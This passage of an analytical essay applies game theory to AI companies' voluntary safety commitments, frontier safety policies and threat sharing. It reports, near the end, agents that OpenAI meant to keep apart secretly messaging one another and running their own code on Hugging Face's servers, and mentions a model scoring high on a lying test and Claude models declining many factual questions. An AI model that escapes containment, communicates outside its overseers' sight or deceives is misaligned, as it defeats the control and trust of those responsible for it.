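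The members must also be willing to withhold trade. Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides, which can make the threat hard to believe. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to carry it out, because a ban on trade stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, gave its members no such reason. It let countries trade permits to pollute, and its compliance plan would have barred offenders from selling them. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) notes that buyers would then have paid more for permits, so they would not have wanted the penalty. Canada expected to exceed its Kyoto limit by about 29 percent, and Barrett writes that it faced no consequences.

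Finally, members must be able to see who has broken the rule. An inspector can check a tanker for segregated tanks or a refrigerator for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's members also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them. Experts advised that this wasn't practical, and members never adopted the ban. A similar ban for greenhouse gases would be even harder to carry out, because officials would need to know how much greenhouse gas was emitted in making almost every product. The internet's rule against forged addresses fails this test as well.

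Trade restrictions can also seem unfair to poor countries that did little to cause the damage. In 1990, rich members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cover poor members' extra costs of complying, and by 2009 they had contributed more than $2.5 billion. Barrett argues that these payments made the threat of trade restrictions legitimate, because a poor country lost nothing by joining. The restrictions may still violate world trade rules against discrimination, although no country had complained when he wrote in 1999.

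### Whether ozone was an easy case

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 members, including every country in the United Nations, and Barrett describes compliance as nearly perfect. Critics can object to comparing it with other treaties because the ozone problem was unusually easy, and Barrett grants much of this. Ozone loss harmed every country, the substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the substitutes cost. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make and sell the replacements.

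Low costs help. In the example above, reducing the cost of the phase-out from 5 to 3 would lower the tipping point from six other members to five. At any cost below 2, a country would phase out CFCs without a treaty, because its own benefit would cover the cost. Some rich countries may have been in that position. If so, the trade restrictions would have mattered mainly for countries that had less to gain or faced higher costs.

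Barrett replies that success still wasn't inevitable and that the treaty's design made a huge difference. This is hard to prove, partly because members never had to impose the trade restrictions, so the threat may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner (2015), who found that, because of the trade rule, ratification by early members led other countries to ratify. This supports the idea of a tipping point, but it doesn't show how many countries would have joined without one.

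The tanker rules are stronger evidence that design matters, because Mitchell could compare two rules for the same problem that covered the same companies and governments over the same period. If compliance had depended on how easy a rule was to meet, independent tanker owners would have obeyed the discharge limit, which was much cheaper to meet than the requirement for segregated tanks.

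## The 2023 White House commitments

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 allow a comparison like Mitchell's of the two tanker rules, because each company made eight different promises on the same terms. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promise to:

1. test their models by having staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behavior, which is known as red-teaming;
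2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests;
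7. study harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. support AI projects that address problems such as climate change and cancer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. By then, several of these companies had also promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies.

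The White House attached no penalty to breaking the promises. It described them as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company that abandons such a promise may still face public anger or government action, if anyone is paying attention. In deciding whether a company was negligent, courts also look at what similar companies do, so a promise that most of an industry keeps can count against a company that ignores it.

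### What the incentives predict

Wildeford describes safety practices in general as a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies that cut corners move faster and spend less. But the temptation to cut corners varies by promise. The table sorts the eight promises by who gains when a company keeps them.

| Promise | Who gains? | Expected compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The company, which finds faults before its customers do | High |
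| Rewards for reporting flaws | The company, which gets extra testing cheaply | High |
| AI for social problems | The company, if it can sell the results | High |
| Public reports | The company when the news is good, and the public when it is bad | Mixed |
| Marking AI content | Everyone, if others use the same format | High once a format is established |
| Sharing information | Each company, if the others share too | Depends on trust |
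| Weight security | The company in part, but mostly the public | Low |
| Research on social harms | Mostly the public | Low |

Marking depends on a network effect. A mark is useful only if websites and apps can read it, and they are more likely to support a format that many AI companies use. The leading format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. Suppose marking its images costs a company $2 million a year and brings it $500,000 for each platform that reads the mark. Marking is then profitable once more than four platforms read the mark.

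Weight security is harder to classify. The White House asked companies to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which they would want to protect anyway. But a thief could use a stolen model to attack other people, and the developer would bear little of that damage. Suppose extra security costs $150 million and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the extra security prevents $1 billion in damage on average. The developer's share is only $100 million, so it loses money on the security whatever its rivals do.

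### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording. They then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024. A company received one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

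The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. None of the other ten scored above 54 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13 percent.

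The table gives the average for each promise. The last two columns come from adding up the individual scores in the study.

| Promise | All 16 companies | Six forum members | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reports | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on social harms | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
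| AI for social problems | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Weight security | 17% | 44% | 0% |

The 17 percent average for weight security follows the study's abstract in scoring Palantir as zero, which brings the number of companies with no points to 11. Elsewhere, the study gives Palantir full marks by default because the company does not develop frontier models, and this raises the average to 23 percent.

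Forum members earned two of their points largely by belonging to the forum, which counted as a way to share information. Leaving out those two indicators narrows the gap between members and the other companies only from 34 to 30 percentage points. But the forum didn't necessarily make its members more careful. They are among the largest AI developers and have the most to lose from a scandal, much as Du Pont did in the chemical industry. All six also signed in the first round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to what the commitments required.

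### Where the prediction holds and where it fails

The highest and lowest scores in the table fit the prediction. Companies scored best on marking, where they had a common format to follow, and worst on weight security, where much of the benefit goes to others. However, the marking result is inflated because half of the companies had no model that produced audio or images and automatically received a full score. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, which was still higher than the average for any other promise. Six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee, while Apple, which did not belong to C2PA, scored zero.

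The scores for public reports also match the companies' incentives. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, and 15 listed prohibited uses, which may help protect the company if a customer misbehaves. Only five published qualifying safety evaluations, and five published the results of adversarial testing.

Red-teaming does not fit the pattern, because a company should want to test its own product, yet the average score was 35 percent. This is partly because companies had to show that they had tested for particular dangers. Salesforce ran 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no points because it gave no evidence that they covered misuse, harm to society and national security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list. A business that sells software to sales teams has good reason to check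 whether its model insults customers, but much less reason to check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Companies may also test their models without publishing the details. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers about their progress. Wang and colleagues report that the answers from six of them showed more action on red-teaming and marking than on sharing information or public reporting. That ranking is closer to the prediction, but it relies on the companies' own accounts.

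The low score for rewarding outsiders is a more serious problem for the theory. Eight companies scored zero, and since a secret reward can't attract outside testers, the lack of public evidence probably means they had no such program. Companies may gain less from finding flaws than the prediction assumed, because an outsider's report can embarrass a company or force it to make an expensive repair. Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that company policies discourage outside testers, who may fear legal action.

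Research on social harms scored higher than predicted, but companies could earn points for actions that required little of them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Twelve companies received the point for advancing AI safety research, but only Google and Inflection received the point for giving their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority.

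The scoring had the opposite effect on the promise to use AI for social problems, because it excluded commercial services, the projects most likely to pay for themselves. Amazon sells AI services to companies that develop drugs and manage energy use, but the researchers gave it no point for this.

Incentives explain the scores best when one promise covers both profitable and unprofitable actions, as the promise of public reports does. The ranking of the eight promises is weaker evidence for this explanation because it depends heavily on how much proof each indicator required.

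### Secrecy and model weights

The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose. The companies had promised to publish reports, but they had not promised any other disclosure. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for withholding it. For example, publishing the details of a security system can help someone break in.

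A zero may be only weak evidence that a company has poor security. Suppose 15 of 30 companies protect their weights well, and five of those 15 publish enough to prove it. The 15 with poor security publish nothing. Of the 25 silent companies, ten, or 40 percent, have good security, compared with half of all 30.

Anthropic's score is an example of this ambiguity. It was the only company to disclose a program for detecting threats from its own staff, but it lost the point for limiting access to weights because its published policy discussed access controls without specifically mentioning weights. Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI scored zero at least partly because they had released the weights of their flagship models for anyone to download, and the promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights.

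Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could be dangerous, but note that at least one company met each of the three security indicators. Companies can therefore disclose something without giving away their defenses. For example, a company could confirm that it has a program to detect disloyal employees without explaining how the program works.

The scores describe public evidence from the end of 2024, so they don't measure how well companies protect their weights in 2026. Customers and rivals still can't tell from using a model how easy it would be to steal. Weight security therefore has the slow-detection problem of repeated games. A company that neglects security saves money immediately, and others may learn of the neglect only after a theft, if at all. Outside auditors could inspect a company's security and keep the details confidential, as the Institute of Nuclear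 Power Operations does with reactors. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on audits.

### Content marking in 2026

Content marking is much easier to check, and it has spread since the study. A C2PA Content Credential is a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. Taking a screenshot or uploading the file can remove it. Google DeepMind's SynthID instead hides a signal in the image itself, which is more likely to survive these changes but carries less information.

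OpenAI began adding C2PA records to its images in 2024. In May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would also use SynthID, a standard from Google, one of its main competitors. It extended its use of SynthID to audio in July. Apple (2026) announced in June that images from its Image Playground app would also carry SynthID. Adopting a rival's standard is consistent with a coordination game.

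The platforms that display the images are further behind. The news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled only 169, about a third. Pinterest did best with images but labeled only 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

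Incompatible formats cause some of these failures. *AI disclosure on social media*, an article from the news media standards body IPTC, discusses a study published by Indicator in March 2026, in which Instagram recognized some images made with Meta AI but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked the images in a field in the file that the other platforms evidently didn't read, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini used C2PA. The platforms may be converging, however. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, when C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated.

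Even with a common format, companies still have some reason to leave content unmarked. Some customers want to pass off AI-generated work as their own, and a company that leaves its output unmarked can win their business. People who want to deceive others need only one such company. People can also sometimes strip marks from a file, so OpenAI designed its public verification tool not to give a definitive result when it finds none.

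Marking can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to send footage to reporters anonymously, but her C2PA-enabled software has her name and email address. To limit this danger, the White House commitment did not require marks to identify the user.

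Companies therefore have good reason to agree on a format, but less reason to mark everything, and the law has begun to add some pressure to do so. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, published on December 2, 2026, cites the European Union's AI Act among the rules that the company's new marks help it meet. Mistral always marks output in its Vibe app, but leaves marking off by default for developers who build their own products on its models, since some may prefer a different system. OpenAI introduced SynthID for images without limiting it to one region. In October 2026 it extended marking to text in the EU, and gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason.

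## Published frontier safety policies

For each dangerous capability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, a company's safety policy lists the safeguards it will have in place before it releases a model with that capability or, in some cases, before it continues developing one. None of the eight White House promises committed a company to any particular action if its tests showed that a model was dangerous.

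METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would test their models for severe risks and act on what they found. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

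Four more companies signed later. METR's updated comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve published policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories were still missing from it in December 2025. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, covers xAI's delay in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher reports that xAI published a draft of mostly placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months after its deadline.

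### What the later companies copied

METR checked each policy for nine elements. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine, so the last column shows which elements the later companies adopted.

| Element | All 12 policies | The nine later policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | 9 |
| Oversight of how the company follows its policy | 12 | 9 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 9 |
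| Protection of model weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 | 6 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | 5 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 7 | 4 |

The two least common elements are also among the most likely to delay a product, because a thorough test is more likely to find a dangerous capability and a stopping rule then obliges the company to act on it. But some companies may omit elements because their businesses differ. Cohere and Nvidia, for example, write more about risks in particular uses of AI than about catastrophes. METR also counts only whether an element appears in a policy, so a company that states an intention to seek outside oversight counts the same as one that has arranged it.

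The policies agree more closely on which dangers to look for. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Six cover AI that speeds up AI research.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such policies, but most of the twelve companies published theirs before those requirements took effect. Some may have expected the laws, so outside pressure could still have influenced their decision to publish.

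### The format as a convention

Once several companies have published policies in one format, a newcomer has good reason to use it too. Officials, customers and job applicants who have read one policy can follow the next more easily. A company that invented its own format would do more work and have a harder time explaining its policy. Most companies already using the format gain from each newcomer, because readers can compare their policies with one more rival's. The shared format is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, although a company with a weak policy may not welcome the comparison.

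Publishing a policy can also benefit a company regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic (2026) reports that its policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and it counts the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success.

The companies have not agreed on a common scale. Anthropic's early policies used "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", to which it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in April 2026. But some thresholds are similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have one for a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The companies have less reason to agree on a scale than railroads had to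 agree on a gauge, because mismatched scales only inconvenience readers.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The new version still lists dangerous capabilities and the corresponding safeguards, and it adds regular public risk reports, but it drops the promise to pause. Dropping that promise lets a company keep training and selling models while others wait, whereas it would gain almost nothing by abandoning the policy's format.

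### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer creates or releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

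OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is a weak limit if other companies adopt the same clause, because the least careful developer can then set the level for everyone. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 8, 6 and 3 on a ten-point scale. If the third releases a dangerous model, the first two can both lower theirs to just above 3.

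The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it may become easier to meet once one dangerous model is available to anyone who wants it, because a second one adds less risk.

The way a company defines a threshold can also let rivals affect its policy. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot change either threshold. Meta considers how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival has already released a model that makes the attack possible, a new Meta model might not count as uniquely enabling it, although the wording leaves this unclear.

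### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training, regardless of what anyone else did, if the growth of its models' capabilities "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as PC Gamer quotes it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

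In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By the time a long laboratory study of biological risk was finished, more powerful models were available.
- The US government had shown little interest in safety rules, so a company that reached a threshold could not count on officials to make others act too.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. The think tank RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

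Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, added a reason that would apply even without a hostile government. Gallagher reports him saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Still, a company should not be the only one interpreting a test result that can force it to stop work.

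Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which the February version defines as models that could compress into one year what took two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
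| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which commits it to very little.

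Outsiders disagree about whether the February change broke a promise. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely still consider the change a breach. Karnofsky is right about the text, but rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

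According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project has accused three other companies of breaking policies that were still in force. Gallagher describes each case and the company's reply.

| Company | Alleged breach | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber risk, without the required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods |
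| Google | In February 2026, it released an updated Deep Think mode without publishing new risk tests, although its score on a reasoning benchmark was 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro | The tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and further safety tests had shown that the update was safe to launch |
| xAI | In August 2025, it set a limit of 50 percent on how often a model could lie in a standard test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

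The case against OpenAI is less clear than the Midas Project suggests. Critics can point out that OpenAI's framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in *any* of the main risk categories, but this instruction appears in a list of *potential* responses to long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 framework, says that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, and only for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but the company was interpreting a rule it had written itself.

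A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean the older tests were run on a different model. This is plausible, but Google's statements do not confirm it.

The evidence against xAI is the strongest because its policy set a numerical limit that anyone could check. The limit didn't stop xAI from releasing the model that allegedly breached it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just under the limit.

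Companies sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year of its policy, including a round of tests finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The lapses were minor, but a deadline does little to constrain a company that can change it after missing it.

These cases come from one watchdog group, which looks for violations, so they are not evidence of how often companies keep their policies. But they show that nobody outside the companies can settle a dispute before a model is released.

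### Temptation or lack of trust

The retreat from unconditional promises could mean the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather race even if the others held back. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not pay for restraint that reduced their returns.

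A stag hunt would also produce this retreat. In both of the two-lab tables at the start, a lab that waits while its rival races gets 1, but would get 4 by racing too. Dropping an unconditional promise to wait therefore makes sense in either game. The games differ only in what a lab does when it expects its rival to wait.

A company in a stag hunt would promise to match careful competitors, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's clause is similar, since its usual safeguards apply unless a rival releases something dangerous without them. But the wording alone doesn't show which game the companies are in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same offers to look responsible, especially if it expected never to have to keep them.

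The timing of Anthropic's change is a little more informative, because it came two months after METR found that seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published conditions for stopping development. Anthropic withdrew its own promise before any rival had forced it to. Either it would have raced whatever the others promised, or it did not trust their promises enough to keep its own.

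Whether a company will keep a safety commitment without outside enforcement probably depends on how much it gives up by doing so. Anthropic adopted its first set of stricter safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for anyone else, and says the cost was reasonable. A company would give up far more by pausing for a long time close to a decisive advance, and might prefer to race even if it fully trusted its rivals to pause too. There may be safeguards between these extremes that companies would adopt if they were confident that others would too.

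Published policies don't yet give labs much confidence that their rivals will wait. In the original stag hunt, a lab should wait only if it sees at least a 3/4 chance that its rival will. Suppose half of all rivals would wait and can all publish convincing evidence of this, but a fraction *x* of the other half can publish equally convincing evidence. A lab that sees such evidence should put the chance that its rival will wait at 1/(1 + *x*), which is at least 3/4 only if *x* is at most 1/3. The evidence is therefore not enough if most labs that wouldn't wait could imitate it, and a lab that grades its own tests can probably produce something persuasive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Its promise to match careful competitors also requires strong evidence about all of them, so doubt about any one releases Anthropic from the promise.

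### When OpenAI reached a threshold

OpenAI faced a test of its threshold commitment in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework required safeguards at that threshold during development as well as at release, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

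Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It reported that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Neither announcement invoked the clause on rivals.

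This is good evidence that a company can keep an expensive promise without a legal penalty, but OpenAI had unusually strong reasons of its own to keep this one. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a second break-in could have hurt OpenAI badly. Network operators were likewise more willing to install filters that protected their own networks. The training pause was also short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had confirmed by September 1 that Astra met the threshold and had set out safeguards for releasing it.

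OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached a Critical level. The company was still rewriting the framework when Astra approached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The cost of withdrawing a promise

A company that withdraws a promise may also damage its reputation. The Wall Street Journal said that Anthropic was dialing back its safety commitments because of competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong. Some outsiders concluded that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

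Such criticism could make investors, customers or staff more reluctant to deal with Anthropic, which would make dropping a promise less attractive. But Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the commitment to pause. Anthropic drew this criticism even though Gallagher credits it with the strongest commitment any frontier developer had made, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. If critics punish a company more for withdrawing a promise than for never making one, other developers have a reason to promise less.

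## Sharing warnings about threats and incidents

A developer that discovers a danger can often help its rivals by telling them about it. It could usefully warn them about:

- attacks on its systems, such as an attempt to steal model weights;
- jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards;
- dangerous capabilities that it finds when testing a model;
- failures of its own models, such as breaking out of a test.

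To share warnings, companies need a common format and channel so that reports reach people who can use them. This is a coordination problem. Companies also need a reason to send reports, which a common format doesn't provide. The sender pays for the staff time and takes the legal and commercial risk, while other companies and the public get most of the benefit. A warning is therefore often a public good, which people can enjoy without helping to pay for it.

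### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest US developers already have a channel for sharing warnings. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws that people could exploit in frontier models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement has no separate category for a developer's own accidents, although an accident may reveal a flaw or capability that it covers.

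The Frontier Model Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep members within antitrust law. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or safety tests. This rule makes it less risky to speak up, because without it a developer that described a dangerous capability might give its rivals an idea for their next product.

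The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and used both to improve their models' safety. The update doesn't say how many warnings were shared or which members sent them. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that doesn't share warnings. Membership is therefore weak evidence of sharing, although it earned companies two points in the study of the White House commitments. The Forum also plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

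### Who has a reason to send a warning

Suppose each of the six members discovers one danger a year that the others don't know about. Sending a warning costs $2 million and saves each of the other five members $1 million. If everyone shares, each member receives $5 million in benefits and pays $2 million, so it ends up $3 million better off than if nobody shared. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a member that keeps quiet still receives the $5 million and avoids spending the $2 million.

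Repeated dealings could help, since the members could all stop sharing after a breach. If the others always noticed one, a member would keep sharing as long as it gave next year at least 40 percent of the weight it gives this year. But a company hiding a danger looks just like one that hasn't found any. If the others had only a one-in-ten chance of noticing a breach, that minimum would rise to 87 percent.

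Economists studied the same problem in ordinary cybersecurity long before frontier AI. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled companies that can learn from one another's security spending. For example, if two companies each need $10 million worth of protection and can learn the equivalent of 30 percent of what the other spends, each can get that protection by spending about $7.7 million. However, each company would rather receive information than share it. Gordon and colleagues concluded that companies would go back on a sharing agreement unless something rewarded them for keeping it.

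*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) is more hopeful. In its model, a company that shares more has reason to invest more in security, and vice versa. Sharing is also more valuable to large companies and to companies whose products are close substitutes. Frontier developers fit this description fairly well, which suggests that fierce competition need not rule out sharing. But both papers are mainly about outsiders attacking a company's computers. A developer that reports a failure of its own model has more to lose, because the report may send customers to a rival.

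A developer is most likely to warn its rivals unasked when it gains from them acting on the warning. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing ways to detect Chinese developers copying their models by training on the models' answers, according to a Bloomberg report described in the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*. A cheap copy of Anthropic's Claude would also compete with ChatGPT, so OpenAI benefits if Anthropic can stop the copying, and nobody needs to force it to send this kind of warning.

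Companies have less reason to prepare a joint response to a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they systematically underinvest in it because a company that keeps staff on standby or agrees to slow down bears the cost, while many others share the benefits. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, since publishing the conditions under which they would act limits their freedom and weakens their bargaining position with regulators.

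Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. Mengesha concedes that companies could still file plans they didn't intend to follow. The argument draws on experience with other public goods and does not measure what AI companies spend, so it can't show how far their spending falls short.

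### Testing each other's models

Rival companies can also look for failures in one another's models, so that no company has to volunteer bad news about its own. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August.

OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some factual tests, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests in simulations, though o3 behaved well. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The two companies could therefore keep safety testing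 separate from a commercial dispute.

An exchange like this partly enforces itself, because if one company refuses access, the other can do the same next time. But this one was a pilot and covered models that people could already use, so it could not have warned anyone about the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face a year later.

### The incidents of 2026

The first warnings about that model were not widely shared even inside OpenAI. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided not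 to stop the test. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' messages. By July 11, the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Nobody at OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to hide the danger from colleagues. Poor communication and judgment seem to have caused the failure, and better incentives between companies would not have fixed them.

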